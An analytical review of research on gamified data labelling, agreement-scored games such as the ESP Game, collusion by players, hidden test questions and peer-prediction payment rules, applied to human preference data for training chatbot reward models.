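### Games for people who are already paid

The people at IBM could stop whenever they liked, but many people who label data for AI companies need the money. Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues, in *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives* (2015), tested whether a game still affects workers who are paid. They hired people through the crowdwork site CrowdFlower to type keywords for pictures. Some used CrowdFlower's ordinary form, and others played Wordsmith, a game with levels, badges and a leaderboard, for the same pay. Players moved up by tagging more pictures and won bonus points for keywords that matched tags already on record.

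In the first experiment, workers earned 2 cents for typing two keywords for one picture. Those who used the game version tagged 32 pictures on average, 31 of them unpaid. The ordinary form ended after one picture, so the experiment can't show how many more its users would have tagged for free. The players' keywords also overlapped more with the recorded tags (52.5% versus 42.9%), and the researchers concluded that gamification improves accuracy.

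Their second experiment doesn't support that conclusion. This time workers earned 10 cents for tagging 11 pictures, drawn from a collection of 2,200 instead of 200. The ordinary form had the highest overlap with the recorded tags, at 48.4%, compared with 45.0%, 41.2% and 47.1% for three versions of the game.

In both experiments, annotators agreed on new keywords more often in the game, but this partly reflects how many keywords they supplied. In the first experiment, players supplied about 206 keywords per picture and the other workers supplied six, so players had far more chances to choose the same word. Agreement was 38% among players and 6% among the other workers. In the second experiment, players of the basic version supplied only about 16 keywords per picture, and their agreement was 11%, compared with 6% with the ordinary form.

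When players tried to leave, two versions of the game offered them a reward, such as a badge or 5 cents, for tagging a few more pictures. In the version where a program chose the offer most likely to work at that point, 77% of players tagged at least one more picture, compared with 27% in the version with random offers. But players who got the tailored offers did not tag more pictures overall. They averaged 30, while those who got random offers averaged 33.

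In *Qrowdsmith* (2023), Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues ran a better test of unpaid work, because they let everyone continue without pay. They recruited 800 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to count objects such as cars and bicycles in street photos. The gamified versions gave one point per photo and had levels, badges, a scoreboard and a chat.

Nearly everyone did extra photos, with or without the game. When only one photo was compulsory, people using the plain version did another 17 on average. So some of the free work in Wordsmith might have happened without a game. The game elements raised the total number of extra photos by about 10%, but the median fell slightly, so a few very keen players probably account for the increase.

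When people tried to leave, some versions also offered them a reward for doing 11 more photos. Of those offered another 50 pence, 35% finished the extra photos, compared with 18% for bonus points, 17% for a special badge and 8% for the power to see another user's answers. The quality of people's work fell after they accepted an offer, and it fell most when the offer was money.

In their abstract, Maddalena and colleagues blame gamification for reducing both the quantity and the quality of the work. Their evidence is weak because the people offered rewards to continue had already decided to stop. They may have been tired or bored, which could explain the decline as well as the reward does. In either case, their advice holds that when quality is critical, it is better to hire more people than to persuade existing workers to stay longer.

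### Paying points for correct answers

Points for volume give people no reason to be careful, so one remedy is to award points only for correct labels. Walter, Kölle and Collmar (2022) did this in *A Gamification Approach for the Improvement of Paid Crowd-Based Labelling*, using a 3D model of part of a German village made of about 50,000 small triangles. Workers classified one triangle at a time as roof, street, vehicle or one of four other types. They earned 10 cents for a job of 20 triangles and could repeat it without further pay.

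In the game version, the screen flashed green and played a pleasant tone after a correct label, and flashed red with an unpleasant tone after a wrong one. At the end, players saw how many labels they had got right and a high-score list. The researchers ran seven campaigns with the game and seven without, with 90 jobs in each campaign.

Players labelled between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many triangles as the other workers. They weren't more accurate, even though they earned points for accuracy. If the campaigns are paired in order, accuracy was lower with the game in six of the seven pairs, and about three percentage points lower on average. Walter and colleagues don't consider the difference significant, and with seven pairs it may be due to chance. Perhaps accuracy didn't improve because workers already had a reason to be careful. The instructions warned them that too many mistakes could affect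 their pay.

Losing three percentage points of accuracy may be worthwhile if the game brings in enough extra labels. In the first pair of campaigns, players labelled 73 triangles each at 73% accuracy, while those without the game labelled 27 each at 75%, for the same money. With nearly three times as many labels, an organiser can have almost every item labelled three times and take the majority answer. On a question with two options, three independent labels that are each 73% accurate give a correct majority 82% of the time. This works only if the errors are random, not systematic.

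The extra work didn't last, either. In three campaigns that let workers return for more jobs, the average number of triangles per job in the game fell from 54 to 46 to 31, while people using the plain version did about 26 throughout. When the researchers admitted only newcomers, the game kept its effect, but they soon ran short of people. The third such campaign took 42 hours, compared with about two hours when workers could return.

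### When the game replaces the task

In the experiments above, annotators did much the same work with or without the game. *Assessment of crowdsourcing and gamification loss in user-assisted object segmentation* (Carlier, Salvador and colleagues, 2016) tests a game that changed the work itself. The task was to separate objects in photos from their backgrounds. One group did this directly with an ordinary tool called Click'n'Cut. Another group played Ask'nSeek, a game that collected the information indirectly from the traces they left while playing. The quality of the results was roughly half as high with the game as with the tool.

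This is the worst result for gamification here, but we can learn little from it about points or leaderboards because the two groups were doing different things. It is more useful as a warning that players may concentrate on the entertaining task when organisers hide a dull one inside it.

Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues (2026) took care to avoid this problem in *Game On*. Workers decided whether a box drawn on a photo contained a car or part of one. The gamified version kept the task the same and added experience points, badges, a progress bar and some choice over the order of the work. The researchers first analysed results from 89 people, then repeated the experiment with 470.

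The two experiments found no overall difference in enjoyment, the number of sessions people completed or accuracy. Women seemed to enjoy the gamified version more in the first experiment, but not in the second. In the second, they did somewhat worse with the game, an effect that did not appear in the first. Subgroup results often change between experiments, which is a good reason to repeat an experiment before redesigning a platform around it.

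Gamification had little room to improve the amount or accuracy of labels in this experiment. Workers could complete at most three sessions of five photos each, and the typical worker in both versions of the larger study completed all three. The typical accuracy score without the game was 0.89 out of 1. So the null result is convincing for short, easy tasks, but a leaderboard might still affect people who label hundreds of photos.

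### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What earned points or progress | Amount of work with the game | Accuracy with the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mekler and colleagues | Each tag | 19–39% more | No clear change |
| Lee and colleagues | Each account identified | 1.9–3.4 times as much as with no feedback | 60–89%, against 75% with no feedback |
| Feyisetan and colleagues, second experiment | Each picture, with a bonus for known tags | Unclear, because the plain version had a limit | 41–47% overlap with known tags, against 48% |
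| Maddalena and colleagues | Each photo | 10% more unpaid work, but a lower median | No clear change |
| Walter and colleagues | Each correct label | 1.2–2.8 times as much | About 3 points lower on average, possibly chance |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Each answer | No clear change, with a limit of three sessions | No clear change |

Whether points reward volume or correct answers doesn't fully explain the results. The IBM displays rewarded only volume, yet two of them had the highest accuracy in their experiment. The German village game rewarded correct answers but produced no improvement. Annotators evidently have reasons to be careful or careless that are unrelated to the score.

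Task difficulty probably explains more. Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiments showed that bonuses help when trying harder leads to better work, and points should work the same way. A little extra searching can help someone match a Twitter account to a colleague. Spotting a car is so easy that extra effort adds almost nothing, and spending longer on an empty text box won't help someone who has no idea what emotion a painting contains.

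Most of these experiments also lasted only minutes, when the points were still new. Only the IBM study followed people for months. In that study, the leaderboard kept people working, while levels had most of their effect on the first day. A one-week trial of a points system may therefore show a strong effect that later fades.

*Quest for quality* (Krohmann, Rank and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 articles on gamified annotation systems and concluded that knowledge of how to design them is still largely immature. Most of the articles describe a particular working system, and its success may depend on who used it and for what. Copying a leaderboard from one project to another is therefore risky.

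None of the six experiments in the table asked people to compare two long pieces of text. Two other studies come a little closer to preference data. Feyisetan and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Carsten Eickhoff and others in which a game produced faster and better judgements of relevance than payment alone. Gamboa and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jenadeleh and others in which people rated the quality of images, which is partly a matter of taste. Immediate feedback made the work quicker and more pleasant, but no more accurate.

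A game needs an answer key to show players whether a label is correct, as the German village game does with green and red flashes. Many comparisons in preference data have no answer key, so points for them must depend on how many labels a person completes or on what other people choose.

Rewarding volume is also riskier when annotators are paid by the hour. People in these experiments could usually produce more labels by staying longer, but a contractor with a fixed shift has to work faster. A contractor who normally compares 20 pairs of answers an hour has three minutes for each. If a leaderboard leads her to do 40% more, roughly the increase in the painting experiment, she has just over two minutes to read the same amount of text.

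## What happens when players score by matching a partner

An organiser without an answer key can still award points when two people independently give the same answer. This rule is called agreement scoring. Strangers who can't communicate have only the item in front of them in common, so if their answers match, the answer probably has something to do with the item. The ESP Game, an image-labelling game that went online in August 2003, made the rule famous, and researchers have since worked out in some detail how people play under it.

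### How the ESP Game works

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University designed the game. They explained in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) that search engines had to guess what a picture showed from the text around it, and that paying people to describe every picture on the web would have been extremely expensive.

The game pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same image. Neither can see what the other types. They enter words until both have typed the same one, though not necessarily at the same moment. That word becomes a label for the image, both players score, and the next image appears. A pair has two and a half minutes for 15 images and earns a large bonus for finishing all of them. Players can skip an image that is too hard, but only if both press the pass button. They are told to "think like each other" and type the same thing, but never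 to describe the image.

The label then becomes a taboo word, which later pairs can see next to the image but may not type. If one pair agrees on "dog", the next pair has to find another word, and "dogs" doesn't count. An image can have up to six taboo words. When pair after pair passes on an image, the game stops showing it for several months.

In the first four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels' quality with three small tests. In one, they randomly picked ten labels that were each attached to more than eight images, including "car", "dog" and "smiling", and looked at the images a search for each label would return. Every image fitted its label.

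They then asked 15 people who hadn't played to type six words describing each of 20 images. For every image, these people came up with at least five of the game's six labels, and the three words they typed most often were all among those six labels. Another 15 people judged the labels directly. On average, they would have used 5.1 of an image's six labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought 0.1 of the six had nothing to do with the image.

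The 20 images came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels, so images that players found difficult may be missing. Still, an error rate below 2% is impressive for players who weren't asked to be accurate. The tests measured only whether the labels were true, not how much they added to what a search engine already had.

### Why "dog" beats "whippet"

Suppose two players see a photo of a whippet and earn 100 points if they type the same word, whatever it is. If 80% of possible partners would type "dog" and 10% would type "whippet", typing "dog" earns an average of 80 points and typing "whippet" earns 10. Even a player who recognises the breed would therefore score eight times as much, on average, by typing "dog".

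A player who recognizes a whippet could type both "whippet" and "dog", but she has an average of only ten seconds per image, and typing "whippet" first uses some of that time on a word that nine partners in ten won't type. If both players type "dog" first, the round ends and the game records "dog", even when both know the breed.

A language columnist for the website Visual Thesaurus played Google Image Labeler, Google's version of the game, which ran from 2006 to 2011. The columnist was thrilled at first by thinking of the perfect word, but the thrill soon disappeared because "perfect labels don't win points".

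Google later varied the score from 50 points for general words to 150 for specific ones, but "dog" is still the best choice in this example. If "dog" scores 50 points and "whippet" scores 150, they earn 40 and 15 points on average. "Whippet" would have to score eight times as many points as "dog" to earn the same average.

*Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006) describes another rule, under which a match earns more points when the image has more taboo words. This rewards players for labeling harder images, but it gives them no reason to prefer one permitted word to another. The taboo list does force players to move on from "dog", but they still do best by entering the remaining word their partner is most likely to choose, and they may try "pet", "brown" and "grass" before "whippet".

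### Low effort as an equilibrium

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) proves this intuition in a model where each image has a set of relevant words, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player privately chooses how much effort to make. Low effort brings only common words to mind, while high effort can bring up any word in the set, although common words still come up more often. Players then decide in what order to type the words they thought of.

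Jain and Parkes first assume that players want to match as early as possible and don't care which word they match on, which fits a timed game where every match earns the same points. They prove that both players making little effort and typing their most common words first is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better on average by changing strategy alone. The result holds unless all words are equally common.

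Low effort is also the best response to a partner who makes a high effort, so a conscientious player gives her partner no reason to make a high effort too. Jain and Parkes's proof doesn't assume that players dislike effort, and adding that assumption would only strengthen the result.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each player thinks of only one word. A player making a high effort thinks of "dog" 60% of the time, "pet" 30% and "whippet" 10%. A player making a low effort never thinks of "whippet", and is still twice as likely to think of "dog" as "pet". The table shows a player's average points per image under two scoring rules. Equal scoring gives 10 points for any match, while rising scoring gives 10 for "dog", 20 for "pet" and 70 for "whippet".

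| Scoring and partner | Player makes low effort | Player makes high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, low-effort partner | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Equal, high-effort partner | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Rising, low-effort partner | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Rising, high-effort partner | 6.0 | 6.1 |

With equal scoring, a player earns more from low effort whatever her partner does. With rising scoring, she does best by making the same effort as her partner. High effort is slightly better when her partner also makes high effort, but worse when her partner makes low effort, because that partner will never think of a word like "whippet".

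The full model gives a similar result. When players want to match on the rarest word they can and don't care how long it takes, typing common words first is no longer a sensible strategy. If both make the same effort, starting with their rarest words is an equilibrium. But low effort is still an equilibrium for every distribution of word frequencies. Players who make little effort match on the rarer of the common words, which is an improvement, but they still won't match on a word like "whippet".

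For high effort to be an equilibrium too, the points must rise steeply enough as words become less common. Raising them at least in proportion to the drop in likelihood is enough, so that a word half as likely as the next more common one to occur to a high-effort partner earns at least twice as many points. English words roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. Jain and Parkes show that for Zipf-like frequencies, it is enough to add the same number of points at each step down the ranking, or to at least double the points at each step.

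Such a scale doesn't guarantee that players will move to the high-effort equilibrium, since nobody gains by moving alone. The organiser also needs to know which words suit an image before deciding how many points each one earns, and the game was meant to find that out. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some points immediately and adding more as later games reveal other words. Players would presumably also need more time, or they would go back to wanting an early match.

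The model does not include taboo words. Jain and Parkes named them as an important subject for future work in an earlier version of the analysis, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (2008).

### A player that never saw the picture

Taboo words are meant to get players to enter less obvious labels, but they also give clues about which labels are likely to match. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) describe a program in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that played Google Image Labeler with human partners without using the images. It typed the words most likely to follow the taboo words, based on the labels on other images. Given the taboo words "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels" and "vehicle" before matching on "truck".

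In 205 games, the program matched its partner on 69% of 1,335 images. It matched on 81% of the 1,105 images that already had taboo words, which implies a success rate of only about one in ten on the rest. The program therefore depended almost entirely on the taboo words, which were meant to make the game harder. The match was usually the second or third word that the human entered, so the program didn't need partners who typed long lists.

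The resulting labels were probably no less accurate than other labels, since a person who had seen the image typed them too. Only 17% of the words the program typed led to a match, so it needed its human partner to confirm which guesses were right. Confirming guesses is useful, but it contributes much less than describing a picture.

Many of the labels were also redundant. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and 68% of those labelled "clouds" also had "sky". More than 10% of all taboo words were colours.

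Robertson and colleagues measured the information in a label as the negative base-2 logarithm of its predicted probability, so a label with a one-in-two chance of coming next adds one bit and a label with a one-in-four chance adds two. On average, the first label on an image added 9.2 bits and the fifth only 7.5, so later labels were more predictable.

Within a single player's list of guesses, however, later words were more informative. The first word a player typed carried 8.7 bits of information on average, while the fifth and later words carried 11.7. But a match often ended the round before players got that far.

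Google gave more points for specific words, but this made little difference to the best way to play. When the researchers set the program to maximise its score instead of its number of matches, its first word stayed the same 95% of the time. They suggested awarding points in proportion to how much information a label gives, or making players wait perhaps ten seconds before a word like "black" could count. They also suggested hiding the taboo words and giving no points for matching on one, which would have removed their program's clues. They left testing these rules on players to later studies.

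### True labels and informative ones

How useful a true label is also depends on what people want to do with it. The label "dog" would help a blind person who wanted to know roughly what was on a web page, but not someone searching millions of dog pictures for a whippet.

In *ClueMeIn*, Harris (2020) measured the difference with 473 photos that were hard to tell apart, such as photos of sailboats or waterfalls. Sixteen students labelled them in a copy of the ESP Game. Another 24 played ClueMeIn, in which one player gives clues to one of several similar photos and the other tries to pick it out. The clue-giver earns more for unusual clues, and the guesser earns more for needing fewer guesses. Part of each player's score depends on how well the pair does together, which discourages useless clues.

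Ten other people then tried to identify the photos from their labels. They were right 68.0% of the time with labels from the ESP Game and 88.7% with labels from ClueMeIn. When they could also see how often players had given each label, the figures rose to 78.1% and 96.6%.

Harris credits the improvement to the game's design, but ClueMeIn also produced more than twice as many labels per photo (9.5 compared with 4.4), and a longer list of clues should make a photo easier to find. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better words. It does show that labels from an agreement game can be too vague for a practical task.

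### Collusion and the defences against it

Players who type "dog" because they expect their partner to type it are playing strategically, but they still have to look at the image. Players who collude, coordinating their answers to raise their scores, may not need to look at it. If everyone types "a" for every picture, for example, every pair matches within a second.

Something like this happened to Google Image Labeler within a month of its launch. Players began typing words such as "abrasives", "carcinoma" and "congenita" whatever the picture showed. The game let people see their partner's guesses after a round, so they picked up the words from strangers without having to arrange it in advance. Some used them for fun and some for points. By early February 2007, Google had filtered out the words and changed the game.

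Players also had a more innocent convention of typing "x" when an image failed to load, because passing earned no points. Giving extra points for rare words makes collusion more tempting, since partners who agree on a word like "carcinoma" could then score far more than they would with "dog".

Von Ahn and Dabbish had anticipated the "a" trick. Their main defence was random pairing, which makes it hard for two friends to cheat together if many people are playing. The chance that two particular friends will meet is 1 in 99 when 100 people are waiting, but 1 in 3 when only four are. Random pairing is also weak against a trick that many strangers know. If 30% of players know to type "a", a player who tries it will match about 30% of the time, and trying it takes one keystroke.

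The ESP Game starts new games only every 30 seconds and pairs people from everyone who has arrived by then, to stop friends from getting paired by logging in at the same moment. This does little when few people are online, and friends can keep trying. The game also doesn't pair players who share an internet address, but a cheater with two connections can still play as both partners.

Another defence is to pair a player with a recording of someone from an earlier session. The game replays that person's words and timing, so a player who types "a" gets no match unless the earlier player did the same. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to use many more recordings if the average time to agreement fell sharply, which would suggest mass collusion. A small group of cheats might not lower the average enough for anyone to notice. Recordings of honest players also don't stop players from scoring with a rule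 such as "type the main colour first", because honest players often type colours too.

The designers also considered banning each answer for the rest of a pair's session and requiring several pairs to agree on a word before it became a label. The ban would stop players from typing "a" for every image, but they could still type "one" for the first image, "two" for the second, and so on. Requiring several pairs would prevent most of this counting, because the same image would have to appear in the same position in several dishonest games. It might not stop a rule based on what players see with the image, such as typing the first letter of the first taboo word. When the game launched, one pair's agreement was enough to create a label.

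Collusion is a greater danger when points are worth money. *Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) describes Picture This, a Microsoft game whose players could exchange points for prizes such as T-shirts and computer hardware. Two players saw a search query and two to nine images, and scored if they both chose the same image as the best result. Whole discussion boards were devoted to cheating at this and other games on the site.

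The designers showed the images to each player in a different order, so partners who agreed to choose the first one would do no better than chance. They also added test queries with an obvious best answer and flagged players who got them wrong. The tests catch bots and people who click without looking. But someone who answers the obvious queries properly and follows a secret rule on the rest can pass every test.

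Random pairing didn't fully prevent cheating here either, because cheats could start several bots at once to improve the odds that two of them would meet, and partners could choose to play together again. To catch the bots, the designers relied on puzzles that are hard for computers and on software that monitored players' behaviour.

### Rewarding agreement on preference questions

Picture This asked people which image they thought was best, so its data is closer to preference data than the ESP Game's. It collected about 18 million pairwise preferences over 34 days. Human partners agreed in about half of their rounds, compared with the 28% that random clicking would produce. Bennett and colleagues could use one group of players' choices to predict what another group would agree on, with about a third as many errors as predictions based on the search engine's own ranking.

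They also compared training on all the choices with training only on those where partners had agreed. One of their models used the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model. Its errors were 34.5% of the search engine's when it was trained only on agreed choices, and 33.4% when it was trained on all of them. Their other two models also improved with the full set. The full set was much larger, which may explain the gain, but even then an organiser who discards disagreements loses useful data. The test included only choices on which partners agreed, so it doesn't measure how well the models captured minority tastes.

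Agreement scoring could do more damage to comparisons of chatbot answers than it did to image labels. In the ESP Game, the safe choice is usually a true word, so the organiser loses detail but gets few false labels. An annotator choosing between answers A and B has no vague but true option, which is why the careful annotators in the earlier arithmetic example scored higher by switching to the wrong answer.

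Annotators can settle on a shared rule without communicating. Suppose everyone else on a project picks the longer answer. An annotator who reads carefully and finds the shorter one better in 40% of comparisons will lose the agreement bonus on all of those. If she always picks the longer answer, she will win the bonus every time and finish much faster. This is the low-effort equilibrium again, except that the labels now contain a systematic error.

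The defences built into games would hardly stop annotators from matching by choosing the longer answer. Random pairing and delays are meant to keep friends apart, but these annotators have never met. A partner whose choices were recorded earlier would have picked the longer answer too. Shuffling the answers hides their original order, but annotators can still see which is longer. Test questions can catch the habit only when the longer answer is demonstrably worse. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules meant to reward honesty without an answer key, also has limits.

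Time pressure makes the shortcut more attractive. Bennett and colleagues think it matters little for image search, where people can judge at a glance, but that documents may need closer reading.

Hacker and von Ahn's game removes the conflict between honesty and points by showing each player two images and asking which one their partner would prefer. An honest guess is then also the best way to score. This could suit a developer who wants to know which of two answers most people would like, but it is a poor way to find out which answer is correct, because it still rewards players for going along with a common mistake.

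## Test questions and payment rules that reward honest answers

Agreement scoring rewards annotators for being predictable, whether or not they are right. To reward honest judgement instead, an organiser can pay annotators for passing hidden test questions with known answers. When no answer is known, the organiser can use peer prediction, which also compares annotators with one another but uses a formula meant to reward honest effort more than lazy agreement.

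### How many tests it takes

Say a careful annotator gets 90% of test questions right, while someone who guesses between A and B gets 50%. The chance of getting exactly k tests right out of n is

P(k right out of n) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where p is the chance of getting one test right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from n. With ten tests and a pass mark of eight, the guesser passes (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 of the time, or 5.5%. The careful annotator passes 93% of the time, so the organiser would wrongly fail one good worker in 14. Twenty tests with a pass mark of 15 do better: 2% of guessers pass and 99% of careful annotators do.

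Few people guess at everything, though. Someone who reads half the comparisons and guesses the rest gets about 70% of the tests right and passes the 20-question version 42% of the time. The organiser needs about 100 tests, with a pass mark of 80, to bring that pass rate below 2% without failing many careful people. If one item in ten is a test, each person has to label 1,000 items to complete 100 tests. A contractor who compares 20 pairs of answers an hour would need 50 hours to do that, including five hours on questions whose answers the organiser already had.

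### Tests that annotators can recognise

Test questions measure annotators' ordinary work only if annotators treat them like any other question. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried two kinds of test on preference data. They hired 90 people through Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons each. Two of the nine were tests, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the basic fee. For 45 people, the tests looked like the other comparisons. The other 45 saw the same two tests with an added line that identified each as an attention check and told them which answer to select.

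People who passed the hidden tests got 92.2% of the other seven questions right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious tests, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The researchers conclude that hidden tests are better at picking out good annotators. That's plausible, since the obvious tests only check whether someone noticed an instruction, but the evidence is weak. An 11-point gap on seven questions is less than one question per person, and anyone who guessed would pass two hidden tests a quarter of the time. Everyone in the experiment faced some kind of test, so the experiment also can't show whether tests make people more careful.

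Annotators can spot even hidden test questions if they are repeated. Good test questions take work to write, so an organiser is likely to reuse them. Suppose a project has 20 test questions that everyone sees and 10,000 ordinary comparisons that each go to one annotator. Two annotators who compare notes will find that they share only the test questions. They can then read those carefully, guess the rest, and earn a perfect score on the tests.

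Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini published an attack of this general kind in 2018. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite it when they warn against having too few test questions, and they suggest keeping between a few tens and a hundred. To find new ones cheaply, they propose running a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons, keeping those where it predicts people's preference with the highest confidence, and having experts remove the bad ones. For the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence, the model's prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the six preference datasets they examined.

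The method could carry the reward model's biases into the tests. A model that overrates long answers will be most confident about pairs where the better answer is also much longer. If most tests come from such pairs, an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will score very well. The experts would have to notice that the correct answer is usually the longer one across the whole set of tests, which is harder than noticing one bad question.

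### Why easy tests say little about close calls

A test question needs an answer that nearly every careful person would give, so tests for preference data use easy comparisons. They can catch people who aren't reading, but they reveal much less about how well someone weighs two decent responses. The seven ordinary questions in the Prolific experiment also had fairly clear answers, so the 92.2% doesn't show how the people who passed would have done on harder ones.

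The obvious alternative is for an expert to check a sample of ordinary labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much this would reveal. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance that annotator and expert agree is then

P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are. For a single comparison, c = 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers answer A and q is the chance that the expert does.

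If both chances are 90%, c is 0.64, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time. A coin-tosser agrees 50% of the time, so a few dozen checks will usually separate them. If both chances are 60%, c is only 0.04 and the careful annotator agrees 52% of the time. Telling 52% from 50%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes nearly 7,000 checks.

In three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues studied, most comparisons were close calls, and it took 100 to 500 checks to tell a fully careful annotator from a somewhat careless one with reasonable confidence. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the checker knows what share of people would prefer each answer. For an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, it could mean checking several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that can afford this could pay experts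 to do the labelling instead.

They suggest showing annotators some comparisons twice instead. A careful person should usually give the same answer both times, even if other careful people would disagree with it, while someone guessing at random will repeat an answer only half the time. If careful people change their minds on 5% of repeats, an annotator who reads half the comparisons and guesses on the rest will be consistent 72.5% of the time, compared with 95% for one who reads them all. The researchers calculate that this method often needs fewer checks than using an expert's answers, especially when most comparisons are close.

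But the model assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would look more careful than someone who reads both answers. So would someone who pastes every comparison into a chatbot that reliably gives the same verdict. The researchers based their comparison on existing datasets and did not try the method on annotators.

### Paying for more agreement than usual

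Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a peer prediction rule in 2013 that looks at several items at once, so that agreement counts only if it is greater than the annotators' general habits would produce. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe how it works. Two annotators each judge several items, at least one of which they share. If they give the same answer on a shared item, each earns a point. The organiser then takes one of the first annotator's other answers and one of the second's, from two different items, and deducts a point from each of them if those answers match. The annotators don't know which items will serve which purpose. On average, each shared item pays

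score = P(same answer on the same item) − P(same answer on different items)

If two honest annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and the correct answer is yes for half the questions, then on a shared question they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. They therefore match 68% of the time. On different questions, they match 50% of the time by chance. Their score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

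Two annotators who always say yes match on every shared item and on every pair of different items, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two who toss coins score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Plain agreement scoring, as in the ESP Game, would have given the pair who always say yes the highest score. Under this rule, neither of them can raise their score by changing only their own answers, because even honest answers would match a partner who always says yes equally often, on average, on shared and different items.

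The reward for honesty shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If only one output in ten is harmful and annotators are still right 80% of the time, each answers "harmless" 74% of the time. Two annotators' answers to different items then match 61.5% of the time, which lowers the score to about 0.06, a third of the score for the same accuracy on balanced questions. Anyone using the rule to find rare harmful outputs would have to pay annotators much more to make reading worthwhile.

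Luck also has a large effect on scores, since each shared item pays −1, 0 or 1. Over 100 shared items, the honest pair in the balanced example should earn about 18 points each, but a total of 11 or 25 would not be unusual. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several rules on three million grades that students had given one another on the edX teaching platform, partly to see how much the scores varied, which they treat as a matter of fairness. The simulation can measure what the rules would have paid, but not how students would have behaved under them.

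Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can also reward dishonest answers when people grade on a scale. If one person gives an essay 1 out of 5, another grader is more likely than usual to give it a 1, but also more likely to give it a 2. Two graders could then earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 questions from online courses, which had 325,523 grades in total. The condition that rules out this trick held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Preference data often uses scales like this, such as Meta's four grades of preference strength.

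The Correlated Agreement mechanism solves this by counting two answers as a match whenever seeing one makes the other more likely. A 1 and a 2 now match, so annotators gain nothing by merging them. Under this rule, no pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and anyone who answers without looking at the items earns strictly less. The proofs of both results assume that an annotator can learn nothing about an item except what the organiser asked about.

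### When a shared cue beats reading

Chatbot answers have other visible features, such as length. Suppose two annotators always pick the longer answer, and the organiser shuffles the order so that the longer answer is A half the time. Their labels match on every shared comparison but only 50% of the time on different comparisons, so their score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, almost three times the honest pair's score.

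The honest pair can't come out ahead by being more accurate. With balanced items and an accuracy of a, their score is 2 × (a − ½)², which is 0.18 at 80% accuracy and reaches 0.50 only at 100%. Even then, they would only tie with a pair who answered without reading anything, and they would take far longer.

The best-paying strategy for one person depends on her partner's strategy. The table shows average scores, assuming careful readers are right 80% of the time and choose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons.

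| | Partner reads | Partner picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator reads | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Annotator picks the longer answer | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If everyone else reads the answers, a rater who switches to picking the longer one loses 0.08 points per comparison, though she might accept that to save three minutes. If everyone else picks the longer answer, she loses 0.40 points by reading, as well as the time. Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, but so is picking the longer answer, which earns more points for less work.

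*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that the problem goes well beyond this formula. Its motivating example is students grading each other's essays, where a quick glance reveals the length, the formatting and the number of grammatical errors. The proof covers any rule that calculates pay only from people's answers and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how those answers will be distributed. Such a rule pays the same for a pattern of answers whether graders judged quality or length. If one pattern pays more than another, judging length could produce the better-paid pattern and judging quality the worse-paid one. If the two patterns pay the same, graders still do better by judging length because it takes no effort to see.

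No payment rule of this type can guarantee that honest answers earn the most. Whether they do in a given project depends on what else annotators can see, and annotators won't always find a cue that pays better. Response length is about as bad a cue as an organiser could face, because everyone perceives it the same way and it varies from one comparison to the next.

### What happened when people played

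Experiments can show whether real people find the better-paid equilibrium. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online test of peer prediction, using a game that several people played together in real time over repeated rounds. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk and paid some by a peer prediction rule and others a fixed amount. According to a later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the researchers explained the general idea and showed the possible earnings, but not the mathematics behind them.

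Players under the peer prediction rule soon began to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid more. Those on fixed pay told the truth more often, although they had nothing to gain from it, so in this game the rule meant to encourage honesty did worse than no incentive. This is the most direct evidence against peer prediction, but the game made coordination easy because players saw what each combination of answers would pay and could adjust from round to round. Annotators who see only one bonus figure at the end of the month would learn to coordinate more slowly, though those on a long project have plenty of time and can often message each other in a group chat.

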